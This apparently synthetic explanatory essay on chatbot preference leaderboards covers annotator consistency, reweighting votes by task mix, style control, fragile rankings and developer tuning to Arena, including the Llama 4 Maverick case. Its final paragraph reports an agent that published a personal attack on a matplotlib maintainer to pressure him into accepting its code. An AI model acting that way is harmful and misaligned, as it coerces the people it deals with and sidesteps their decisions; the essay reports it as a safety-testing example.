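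A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's magistral-medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 or over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in votes could move them several places. But that affects all three comparisons, so age probably matters more than politics or ethnicity.

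SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard from the data-labelling company Scale AI, collects votes during ordinary use. People chat with models on the company's app, which occasionally invites them to compare two answers. They can decline before seeing either answer, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that voters are unpaid but get free access to expensive models. Voters come from every inhabited continent, but 88.6% have a degree and only 7.4% are 55 or over. Splitting the votes by age doesn't make the older voters typical of people their age.

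Gu and colleagues analysed 108,176 of Showdown's comparisons and found that profession affected which models people preferred, even after adjusting for topic. On coding requests, software engineers liked the Claude 4.5 models more than other users did. But with so many votes, even a small effect is statistically significant, and the published test results imply that knowing someone's profession improved the fit to individual votes by less than 1%. Engineers may also ask harder coding questions, so their different ranking needn't reflect different taste.

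A model's rank can differ much more between benchmarks than between groups within one benchmark. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36th place among American groups and 39th among British ones, out of 54 models. In K-Bench, the same model competed for first place on scientists' requests. The gap has several possible causes, since fewer than 3% of HUMAINE's conversations included requests for technical help and K-Bench used judge models. Someone choosing a model for a laboratory would still learn little from HUMAINE's American or British ranking.

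### What agreement rates can and can't establish

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators give the same answer. Kappa adjusts this share for the agreement expected by chance. The PhD students in *VisionArena* agreed 77% of the time excluding ties, which is a kappa of about 0.54 if each side won about half of the comparisons.

Counting ties can greatly lower measured agreement. With ties included, the PhD students' agreement fell to 59%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas, two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, one chose a tie and the other picked a winner. Benchmark makers should publish all three figures, since a reader who sees only "44% agreement" might think the annotators wanted opposite things in the other cases.

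High agreement doesn't show that a benchmark measures helpfulness, because annotators can share a bias. If they all prefer longer answers, they will agree nearly all the time, but the benchmark will be measuring length. Some leaderboards therefore use style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that in three preference datasets the winning answer was, on average, the more agreeable one, and agreeing with people doesn't always help them.

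Judge models make it especially easy to mistake consistency for accuracy. Two judge models in *Distill, Debate, Discover* gave exactly the same verdict as each other 82% of the time, but each agreed with people only about 64% of the time. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a model reproduced its own judgments of research papers more closely than human annotators reproduced theirs, and warned that a model can repeat the same bias every time.

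### A minimal annotator check

A benchmark doesn't need to repeat every question to find out whether its annotators have stable preferences. A basic check would include the following:

1. Describe who the annotators are, how they were recruited and paid, and whether they wrote the requests. Publish the exact instructions.
2. Offer "no difference" and "can't judge" as separate answers.
3. Show each annotator a few earlier pairs again after a delay of days, with the answers in reverse order.
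4. Include some pairs with identical answers, which should be ties, and some where one answer is plainly wrong.
5. Reword the question for some of the pairs, and ask a few annotators to explain what they took it to mean.
6. Report how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other, with and without ties.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows why the third and fourth checks are both necessary. Its annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. They gave identical answers the top score in 46 of 48 cases, so they were clearly paying attention. But when they saw 24 ordinary pairs again in reverse order, they repeated their exact overall rating only 16 times. Most changes were small, and the average change across all 24 pairs was a third of a point.

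The number of repeats also matters. With 75, as in the memory study, the margin of error on a 68% rate is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 330 repeats, or more if they came from only a few people. That is feasible for a benchmark with thousands of votes. It would be harder for anonymous voting sites, but they could invite returning visitors to repeat a comparison they judged before.

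If some annotators are very inconsistent, the benchmark's makers should publish the ranking both with and without them. They should also check whether excluding them mainly removes one group, such as older people, who chose ties more often in HUMAINE. A filter meant to remove noise could also remove users the benchmark is supposed to represent.

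## Weighting votes so that the score fits the intended users

A rating averages over all the votes, so the mix of tasks people voted on can determine which of two models ranks higher, even if the benchmark's makers never chose that mix.

Suppose that model X beats model Y in 70% of coding comparisons but in only 45% of all other comparisons. (These win rates are invented.) If coding makes up a share c of requests, X's overall win rate is

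0.70 × c + 0.45 × (1 − c)

This equals 50% when c is 0.2, so X leads if coding makes up more than 20% of requests, and Y leads if it makes up less. Real products have coding shares both above and below 20%. On SEAL Showdown, Scale AI classed 12.4% of prompts as coding.

| Source of requests | Coding share | X's win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4% | 46.0% | Y |
| SEAL Showdown | 12.4% | 48.1% | Y |
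| Arena | 26% | 51.5% | X |
| Claude.ai | 35% | 53.8% | X |

This can happen even when everyone votes carefully. Someone who chose X because it led on Arena, and then made the usual mix of ChatGPT requests, would have the model that loses 54% of comparisons.

### Reweighting the score

If a benchmark publishes a score for each category, anyone can recalculate the total for a different group of users:

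score for the intended users = Σ (category's share of demand × score in that category)

The sum runs over all categories, and the shares add up to 1. Survey researchers call this weighting post-stratification, and use it when, for example, too many graduates have answered a poll. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to difficulty. The project rewrote test prompts in different people's writing styles, but usable rewrites were probably easier to produce for easy questions. To correct for this, it sorted the prompts into ten difficulty levels and weighted each level by its share of the original test.

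Another way is to weight each vote by its category's share of demand divided by that category's share of the benchmark. To make Arena's votes match ChatGPT's mix, each coding vote would count as 0.04/0.26, or about 0.15 of a vote, and every other vote would count as about 1.3. Arena's published categories overlap, so someone would first have to assign each prompt to just one of them.

The category scores should be win rates, not ratings. Suppose a model wins 99% of comparisons on a tenth of requests and 45% on the rest. Its average win rate is 50.4%, which is practically a tie. Averaging the rating differences instead would put it 48 points ahead, which implies a win rate of 57%, because very one-sided results convert to disproportionately large rating differences.

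Arena already weights its votes, but for other reasons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since July 2025 it has given less weight to pairings of models that come up often, so that heavily tested models don't dominate. It also caps the votes it keeps on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. The cap is a sensible defence against people who repeatedly paste in the same test question. But if thousands of visitors really want the same thing, the cap also makes their request count for less than its share of demand.

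### Where reweighting fails

Leaving a category with no votes out of the sum amounts to assuming that the models would do as well there as they do on everything else. If X wins 51.5% of comparisons on the 90% of demand that a benchmark covers, its true win rate could be anywhere from 46% to 56%, depending on how it does on the other 10%.

Categories with few votes are nearly as bad, because reweighting magnifies their errors. Reweighting Arena's votes to match ChatGPT's mix of requests would leave 1,000 votes about as informative as 800 unweighted ones. Reweighting a benchmark with 4% coding to match Claude.ai's 35% would leave 1,000 votes less informative than 300 unweighted ones, because 40 coding votes would determine more than a third of the score.

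Ranking models on a rare kind of request may take an impractical number of votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounted for only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts. It estimates that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, which would require collecting about a million votes in total.

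They propose predicting the missing votes. They trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and rate each of 130 models on it. To rank models for a company, they would run the company's past prompts through it, average the predicted win rates and fit one set of ratings to the result. In January 2025 they used the predictions to send each Arena prompt to a suitable model. This combined system scored 25 points above the best single model, which suggests that the best model does vary from prompt to prompt. However, Arena's visitors were the judges in this test. For requests that those visitors rarely make, the predictions depend on whatever similar prompts the training data contains.

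A large category can also contain less information than its size suggests. SWE-bench's tasks come from a limited set of software repositories, and a model that handles one repository well may do well on all of that repository's tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) therefore resampled whole repositories instead of single tasks. This changed which models belonged in the leading group on some versions of SWE-bench.

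Differences within a category are harder to spot. X's 70% win rate on coding could come from winning 80% of comparisons on web pages, which make up two-thirds of the coding votes, and 50% on spreadsheet formulas. For office workers whose only coding requests are for formulas, X would tie with Y on coding and lose on everything else, so Y would lead overall unless all their requests were for coding. The reweighted score would not show this, because it is calculated as if the intended users' coding requests were like the benchmark's.

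The demand shares are uncertain too, but this matters only if the range of plausible shares includes the point where the lead changes. On ChatGPT, coding's share stays well below 20% even if all technical help counts as coding, so Y leads either way. For Claude, the leader depends on how coding is defined. X leads if we use the 35% of conversations that matched computing occupations, but Y leads narrowly if we use the sixth of outputs that were code or technical work. The demand share therefore has to use the same definition of coding as the benchmark's category.

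The 20% threshold is an estimate. If X's true win rate outside coding were 47%, the lead would change at a coding share of 13%, and if it were 43%, at 26%. A benchmark would need about 2,400 votes outside coding just to measure that win rate with a margin of error of two percentage points.

### How much rankings depend on the mix

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this. Averaging over a benchmark's prompts makes sense if they are a random sample of what users will ask, and the researchers argued that they generally aren't. They tested 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks. Three had right answers and the fourth scored news summaries against reference summaries, so none was a preference benchmark.

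The researchers showed that models tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts more often than chance would explain. A benchmark with many such prompts in effect counts one strength or weakness several times. The researchers grouped prompts by which models had answered them correctly and tried several ways of weighting the prompts within these groups. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking.

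They also drew 100,000 random sets of weights, giving every prompt its own weight. Scores moved by up to 10% on the three tests with right answers and up to 3% on the summaries. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws, while swaps almost never happened on the summaries.

The ANLI result is weak evidence about users. Weighting prompts at random in this way is the same calculation as the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method for estimating how much a result would vary with a different random sample. The swaps mainly show that ANLI's 1,200 prompts weren't enough to separate two nearly equal models. A real change of users would shift the weights of whole groups of related prompts together.

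The same study also found that prompts with similar wording had clearly similar patterns of success only on the news summaries. On ANLI, the patterns were instead related to people's explanations of why models had gone wrong, such as failing to add up numbers. If that holds more widely, the topic labels used for reweighting can miss the differences that separate models.

Later findings differ on how much the mix matters. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) assembled test sets with different mixes of subjects and compared the ranks that each model received. About 53% of these comparisons in English and 54% in Korean showed statistically significant differences. However, a statistically significant difference can be small, and the overall order of the leaderboard sometimes stayed the same.

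*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It tried weighting all subjects equally, weighting them by number of questions, and doubling the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models ranked in the same order under all three, although their scores changed, and the leading model was always about ten percentage points ahead of the second. *DashArena* (2026), which compares eight models at building interactive data dashboards, gave every topic equal weight and found that only two models swapped places, and their margins of error already overlapped.

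These results are compatible. In a direct comparison between two models, reweighting can reverse their order only if each wins at least one category, and it is most likely to do so when their overall scores are close. MMLU and DashArena also cover a much narrower range of work than a general chatbot does, so their stable rankings are weak evidence that Arena's ranking would hold for ChatGPT's users.

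### Style control

Reweighting by task leaves another part of the score untouched, the effect of how an answer looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe a way to estimate this effect and remove it. They add four measurements to the Bradley–Terry model: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, and on Arena's usual scale, the formula becomes

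P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + g × z)/400))

where z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens count for a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, and for almost nothing when they have 500 and 520. The number g is how many rating points length is worth, and the computer estimates it from the votes together with the ratings.

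If g were 100, an answer three times as long as its rival would gain 50 points. If the two models had equal ratings, the longer answer would then win 57% of the votes. The calculation can separate length from ability because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are longer, the extra wins raise g rather than the ratings.

When Arena introduced these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. Scale AI found a similar pattern on SEAL Showdown, where an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won only 20% of the time. With controls for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth.

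Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adding these controls lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

### Is style a bias or part of what users want?

Some of these preferences don't reflect usefulness. SEAL Showdown's users tended to favour answers that took longer to load, although they presumably didn't want to wait. Scale AI suggests they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. Judge models have similar problems. Two of the judges in the MT-Bench study nearly always preferred an answer padded with a repeated list, and *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judge models' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

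But style is often part of what makes an answer good. A numbered list is easier to follow while cooking than a paragraph, and a birthday message should be warm. In Arena's data on tone, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". Controlling for tone would treat part of a good roast's success as a distortion.

The statistics can't settle the argument, because longer answers may win by containing more useful material. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this with the example of a reasoning question where a worked explanation makes the answer both longer and better. Loading time raises the same problem. When Scale AI controlled for it alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that thinks before answering fell from second place to seventh. If thinking makes answers better as well as slower, part of that fall came from removing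 credit for better answers.

Using a single value of g also assumes that length matters equally for every request. Someone who asks for a phone number wants a much shorter answer than someone who asks for a draft contract, so the estimated effect of length depends on the mix of requests, just as the ratings do. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard's default to the ordinary ratings for a similar reason. It had found that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, and it used the ordinary ratings while it studied those effects.

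Which score to use depends on the decision. The controlled rating estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. This helps a developer who can tell a model to be brief, or someone who mostly cares whether the content is right. The uncontrolled rating is closer to the experience of a person who will use the chatbot without adjusting its style, even though it includes preferences they might regret. A benchmark should publish both ratings, along with the size of each style effect.

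An experiment would give better evidence than either rating. Researchers could rewrite one answer as a padded version and a plain version with the same content, show each user one of them at random, and later ask whether it had helped. This would show whether the version that wins votes is also the more useful one.

### Battles in Direct

Arena's task mix can change when Arena changes how it collects votes. Visitors can compare anonymous models or chat with a single model in Direct mode. In a February 2026 help page, Arena told users that comparisons would occasionally appear during Direct chats and that they would return to the chat after voting.

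Arena converted 10% of direct-chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. On 12 May 2026 it began counting votes from these comparisons towards its leaderboards, and said it would gradually add those collected since March. The extra votes narrow the margins of error. They also come from people in the middle of a task, who may resemble ordinary users more than visitors who came to compare models do.

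The new votes come with earlier conversation attached, and more of them involve long queries, hard prompts, coding and following detailed instructions. Arena hasn't said how large this shift is, but even a modest one could affect the scores. If coding rose from 26% to 33% of all votes, X's lead over Y in the example above would grow from about 10 points to 23 with no change in either model. That would make the ranking more relevant to programmers and less relevant to the average ChatGPT user.

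Arena found two new biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model, as it had for style, so that neither would skew the ratings.

The advantage for models from the same company fits an earlier finding. In its July 2025 data, LMArena found that Gemini models won less often on follow-up questions than on opening ones, but the drop was smaller when another Gemini model had written the preceding answer. A model may continue more smoothly from text like its own. It makes sense to remove this advantage from a general ranking, because companies with popular chatbots would otherwise benefit from their popularity. But someone who always talks to one company's model will benefit from the advantage in practice.

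When someone in a direct chat skips the comparison, Arena drops the case, so every vote from these chats picks a winner. Adding a term to the statistical model can't correct for this. Some people probably skip because they see no difference between the answers, and if so, the remaining votes make the models look further apart than most users find them.

### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that the fewest votes they had to remove to change the leader was two, out of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes. Removing them made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

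Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings to confirm that the models swapped places. A vote has more influence when its result is more surprising. In both of the decisive votes, a leading GPT-4 model lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one vote and 45th in the other.

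| Votes or games | Removals needed to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's rankings are less fragile because it has expert annotators and carefully written questions. A simpler explanation is that MT-Bench included only six models, so the leader may have been further ahead. Their analysis shows that rankings are more fragile when the ratings are closer.

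Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told The Decoder that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention. A judge model also rated both votes as atypical. But an unusual vote can be sincere. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. This carries the same risk as excluding inconsistent annotators.

The ranking is more stable under ordinary chance than the two votes might suggest. When the researchers removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset in the table, the leader never changed. In their main test, the researchers looked for the worst possible removal, and a very small one is enough to swap two models that are almost tied. A near tie is fairly harmless for a person choosing between those models, since either would serve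 about equally well on that mix of requests.

A ranking can pass this test even if its sample is badly unrepresentative. Suppose X and Y meet in a million Arena comparisons and X wins 51.5% of them. Erasing X's lead would require deleting 30,000 of its wins, or 3% of all the votes, so by this measure the result is more robust than MT-Bench's. Yet Y is still the better choice for people whose requests match the ChatGPT mix, and another million votes from the same visitors would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

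Arena now shows the range of positions, from best to worst, that the margins of error allow for each model beside its rank. The range helps readers identify near ties. It doesn't show how ranks might change with different users, because the margins of error apply only if the same kinds of people keep asking for the same mix of things.

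## Detecting when models have been tuned to the benchmark

A benchmark can represent its users well when it opens but poorly a year later, even if the users and their requests stay the same. Suppose voters usually pick the more useful answer but lean slightly towards a friendly tone. While developers ignore the benchmark, friendliness varies roughly at random between models, so the ranking mostly follows usefulness. Once a high rank brings publicity and investment, developers have a reason to make their models friendlier, and the ranking increasingly reflects how hard each developer worked on friendliness.

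This is an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applied the law to Chatbot Arena, using data on about two million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

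Developers can test several variants of a model and publish only the best result, or train a model on the benchmark's own requests and votes. Either method can raise the score without making the model more useful to most people.

### Publishing the best of several variants

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, all with a true rating of 1400. Each measured rating will be slightly off, because it comes from a limited number of votes. If these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the ten ratings will on average be

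1400 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 1415

The 1.54 is the average maximum of ten random draws from a standard bell curve. The published score is therefore about 15 points too high, even though every vote was honest and counted correctly. That was about the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in September 2026. The average maximum is 0.56 for two variants and 2.25 for fifty.

More votes reduce the error. Singh and colleagues calculate that its standard deviation for evenly matched models is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. This gives 11 points for 1,000 votes (Arena's current minimum for a listing) and 6 points for 3,000.

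Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. To count them for The Leaderboard Illusion, researchers ran a script on the site from January to March 2025 that asked unnamed models who had trained them. In 5,864 comparisons, they found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic labs. Arena's leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta. The count relies on models identifying their makers correctly. Meta was about to release Llama 4, so it was probably testing more than usual.

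The researchers then submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlapped. They did, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from such chance differences. With margins of about 21 points either way, publishing the better of two identical copies' scores would add about 6 points on average.

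### How much does private testing help?

The two sides gave very different estimates of the total gain. The main text of the revised paper estimates a gain of about 50 points for twenty variants, though a summary box still gives 100 points for ten. LMArena's simulation found a gain of about 11 points for fifty variants with 3,000 votes each.

Most of this gap comes from different assumptions. LMArena simulated identical variants, whose scores can differ only by luck. For the same case, Singh and colleagues' appendix gives about 18 points, but its approximate formula overestimates the exact answer, which is about 14. The two sides therefore nearly agree about the effect of luck. The 50 points come from assuming that some variants really are better than others at winning votes.

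Suppose the true ratings of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the chance error is still 10. The top-scoring variant will, on average, score 34 points above the average of the ten. About 7 of those points are luck. The other 27 or so will remain however many people vote, because Arena's visitors prefer that variant.

LMArena sees nothing wrong with this part of the gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the simulation, describes helping to select the best model as part of a benchmark's purpose. That is reasonable if Arena's visitors want the same things as the model's eventual users. If they don't, the developer has chosen the variant that best suits the visitors, and that variant's rank will overstate how much other users will like it. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reports that Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst has said Arena doesn't show whether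 a model suits Cohere's business customers.

Singh and colleagues also disagree with LMArena about whether the testing was fair. LMArena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. Singh and colleagues think only some developers knew they could test several variants at once. They repeated their main findings at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

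Under its April 2026 rules, Arena still lets developers test several variants and withdraw a variant during testing, and it sends them the results privately. When a developer releases a model tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes.

New votes correct a rating that was inflated by luck, but only gradually if Arena adds them to the old ones. A rating that starts 15 points too high would still be 7 or 8 points too high after the number of votes doubled. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the error at once. The rules don't specify which method Arena uses.

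They also don't require anyone to publish the number of variants. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked for a footnote on each top model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. Arena has published only the overall total, which was more than 300 pre-release tests by May 2025.

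### Training on the benchmark's requests and votes

A developer that runs its own model can collect every request the model receives on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Private testing adds to a developer's share. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three.

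LMArena disputed an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The 8.8% covered only fully open-source models, not open-weight ones such as Llama. Adding the two groups in the revised paper gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model to find out how much Arena data could help. Each copy was trained for the same length, but with a different share of Arena data. A judge model compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, the set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena.

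| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard has a fixed set of requests and no human voters, so the result doesn't show how far a model would climb on the live site. That is a fair objection to applying the numbers directly to Arena.

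It is also unclear whether the model learned Arena's quirks or became better at answering people. The researchers' other training data covered instructions, languages, maths and code, and may have contained fewer of the things people ask chatbots. InstructGPT improved for OpenAI's customers partly because its training included requests like theirs, which is a legitimate way to improve a model. A multiple-choice exam can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would run the three copies on real requests from elsewhere, such as WildChat, and have people who don't use Arena judge the answers. If most of the gain disappeared, the training had fitted the model to Arena.

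The paper has no direct evidence that any company trained on its Arena data, although the researchers think it likely. Arena's current rules permit at least some of this, since the site gives developers conversations from pre-release tests to help them improve their models.

### Removing old models

Arena also decides which models stay in the comparisons, and therefore which developers keep receiving data. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones, a fairly small difference.

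A removed model keeps a rating based on what visitors asked while it was active. The researchers simulated four models, one of which lost to one rival 90% of the time on one type of task but beat it 80% of the time on another. When they removed this model before the second type became common, its final rank was too low, and the ranks of the other three changed as well. The simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking, but because the researchers chose extreme win rates, it gives little indication of how much removals distorted Arena's ranking. Arena now publishes a list of retired models.

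### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-documented case of tuning for Arena is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. At its launch in April 2025, Meta's announcement, quoted by Willison, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but Meta released a different model for download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

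LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The model's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the model only from second place to fifth. This suggests that the adjustment missed much of what voters liked, perhaps including tone and emojis, which LMArena later added to its controls.

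Meta had labelled the version as experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised models. But there was no warning that the score didn't apply to the free model. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the listed version to appeal to voters.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets. That may well be true, since a developer can learn what voters like without seeing the questions in advance. Mark Zuckerberg later said in an interview that it had been relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick to rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. Willison quotes the interview in *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”*.

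Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and said the results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports this, but also reports him saying he had almost no involvement in the later Llama models, so he may not have known the details. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the company tested the listed version against the 27 private variants and picked the winner.

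Under Arena's current rules, a developer that offers a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. These rules should prevent a repeat of the Maverick mismatch, but a developer can still tune a model for voters and then release it unchanged.

### Why new prompts don't prevent tuning

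Arena's usual defence against tuning is that its visitors keep asking new things. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. It converted each prompt into an embedding and counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7, a threshold chosen by reading examples.

About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day. Fewer than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. Many of the repeats were greetings, which made up 2.1% of the data, or favourite test questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry". These questions became more common when a new model came out, which is also when its first rating is being decided.

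Singh and colleagues checked 197,217 prompts that Cohere received through Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. About 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January. The two studies measured repetition differently, but both found that most prompts are new.

New prompts make it much harder to win by memorising answers. But they do little to stop a developer from learning what voters like, because the same habits can win votes on almost any request. If ending every answer with a warm compliment raised a model's win rate from 50% to 55%, the model would gain 35 rating points, even if no prompt was repeated.

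Developers may soon be able to learn voters' tastes without waiting for votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also ranked models with reward models since July 2026. These are trained on past votes to predict which answer people will prefer, and a reward model's predictions for the same answers don't change until someone retrains it. A developer who could submit answers to one repeatedly, or build a close copy, could cheaply train a model to produce answers that it ranks highly.

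### Signs that readers can check

The easiest check is whether the listed model is the one people can use. Readers should compare the full names, including dates and words such as "experimental", and treat a score marked preliminary with caution.

Readers can check whether a model's score fell after release, because Arena publishes a dataset of all its past leaderboards. If the developer picked a variant that had scored well by luck, we would expect its score to drop by about 10 or 15 points as new votes arrive. Ratings also shift when visitors' requests change, so the drop should be compared with changes in other models' scores over the same weeks. A steady score makes luck less likely, but doesn't rule out tuning to voters' tastes.

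A large fall under style control suggests that a model's rank depends heavily on presentation, but a small fall is less informative, as the Maverick case showed.

Other benchmarks provide a further check. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time, using an index that combines many tests. That is a good result, but well below second. Such a gap can also arise because the tests measure different things. A gap is more suspicious when a company's new model scores much higher than its predecessor on one leaderboard but barely improves on several others, especially those with different voters.

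Finally, when a site publishes a sample of its comparisons, as LMArena did for Maverick, readers can check whether the winning answers contain better information or mainly more headings, praise and emojis. They can then send some of the same requests to the released model and see whether it answers the same way.

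## Using unusual scenarios, and what they cannot predict

A benchmark of rare requests can be the best way to find out which model handles very hard work, or whether a model will help someone plan an attack. But it is a poor guide to everyday usefulness, so people go wrong when they read its results as a description of ordinary use.

### Why test what few people ask for

Ordinary requests no longer separate strong models very well, as the near ties at the top of Arena's text leaderboard show. Claude Fable 5 leads Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 by only six points, although it costs $40 per million tokens and Muse Spark costs $3.50. Someone with everyday requests could reasonably choose the cheaper model, but a chemist or a tax lawyer needs a harder test to choose between them.

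Tests with right answers have the same problem. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors point out that language models now score above 90% on popular exams such as MMLU. This leaves little room to tell the models apart, so they wrote a much harder exam.

Arena did something similar for preferences in November 2025 with Arena Expert, a leaderboard that counts only votes on the most demanding prompts. Arena picks these for how specific they are and how much reasoning they need. They make up 5.5% of all prompts, while the site's older "hard" category includes about a third.

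LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the general and expert rankings, using data from 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Grok 4.1 had 1465 points and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460. On expert prompts, Grok had 1440 and Opus had 1545. Under the usual formula, Opus would win about 65% of expert comparisons against Grok. It would have to win about 48% of the rest to be five points behind overall. Both rankings can be right, and most visitors would do very slightly better with Grok.

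LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. That may be part of the reason, but a wide gap doesn't show that a test is good, since prompts about chess openings might separate the models just as widely. It is also unclear which qualities earn a model a higher score on expert prompts. Thinking models, which reason at length before answering, typically gained 15 points on them, while other models typically lost 9. Yet the biggest gain was 85 points, by Opus 4.5 without extended thinking, compared with only 52 for the same model with it.

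Safety testers have a stronger reason to look for unusual cases, because even very rare failures can matter. At ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure in one message out of ten million would happen about 250 times a day. Some failures matter even if they happen once. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into changing his mind.

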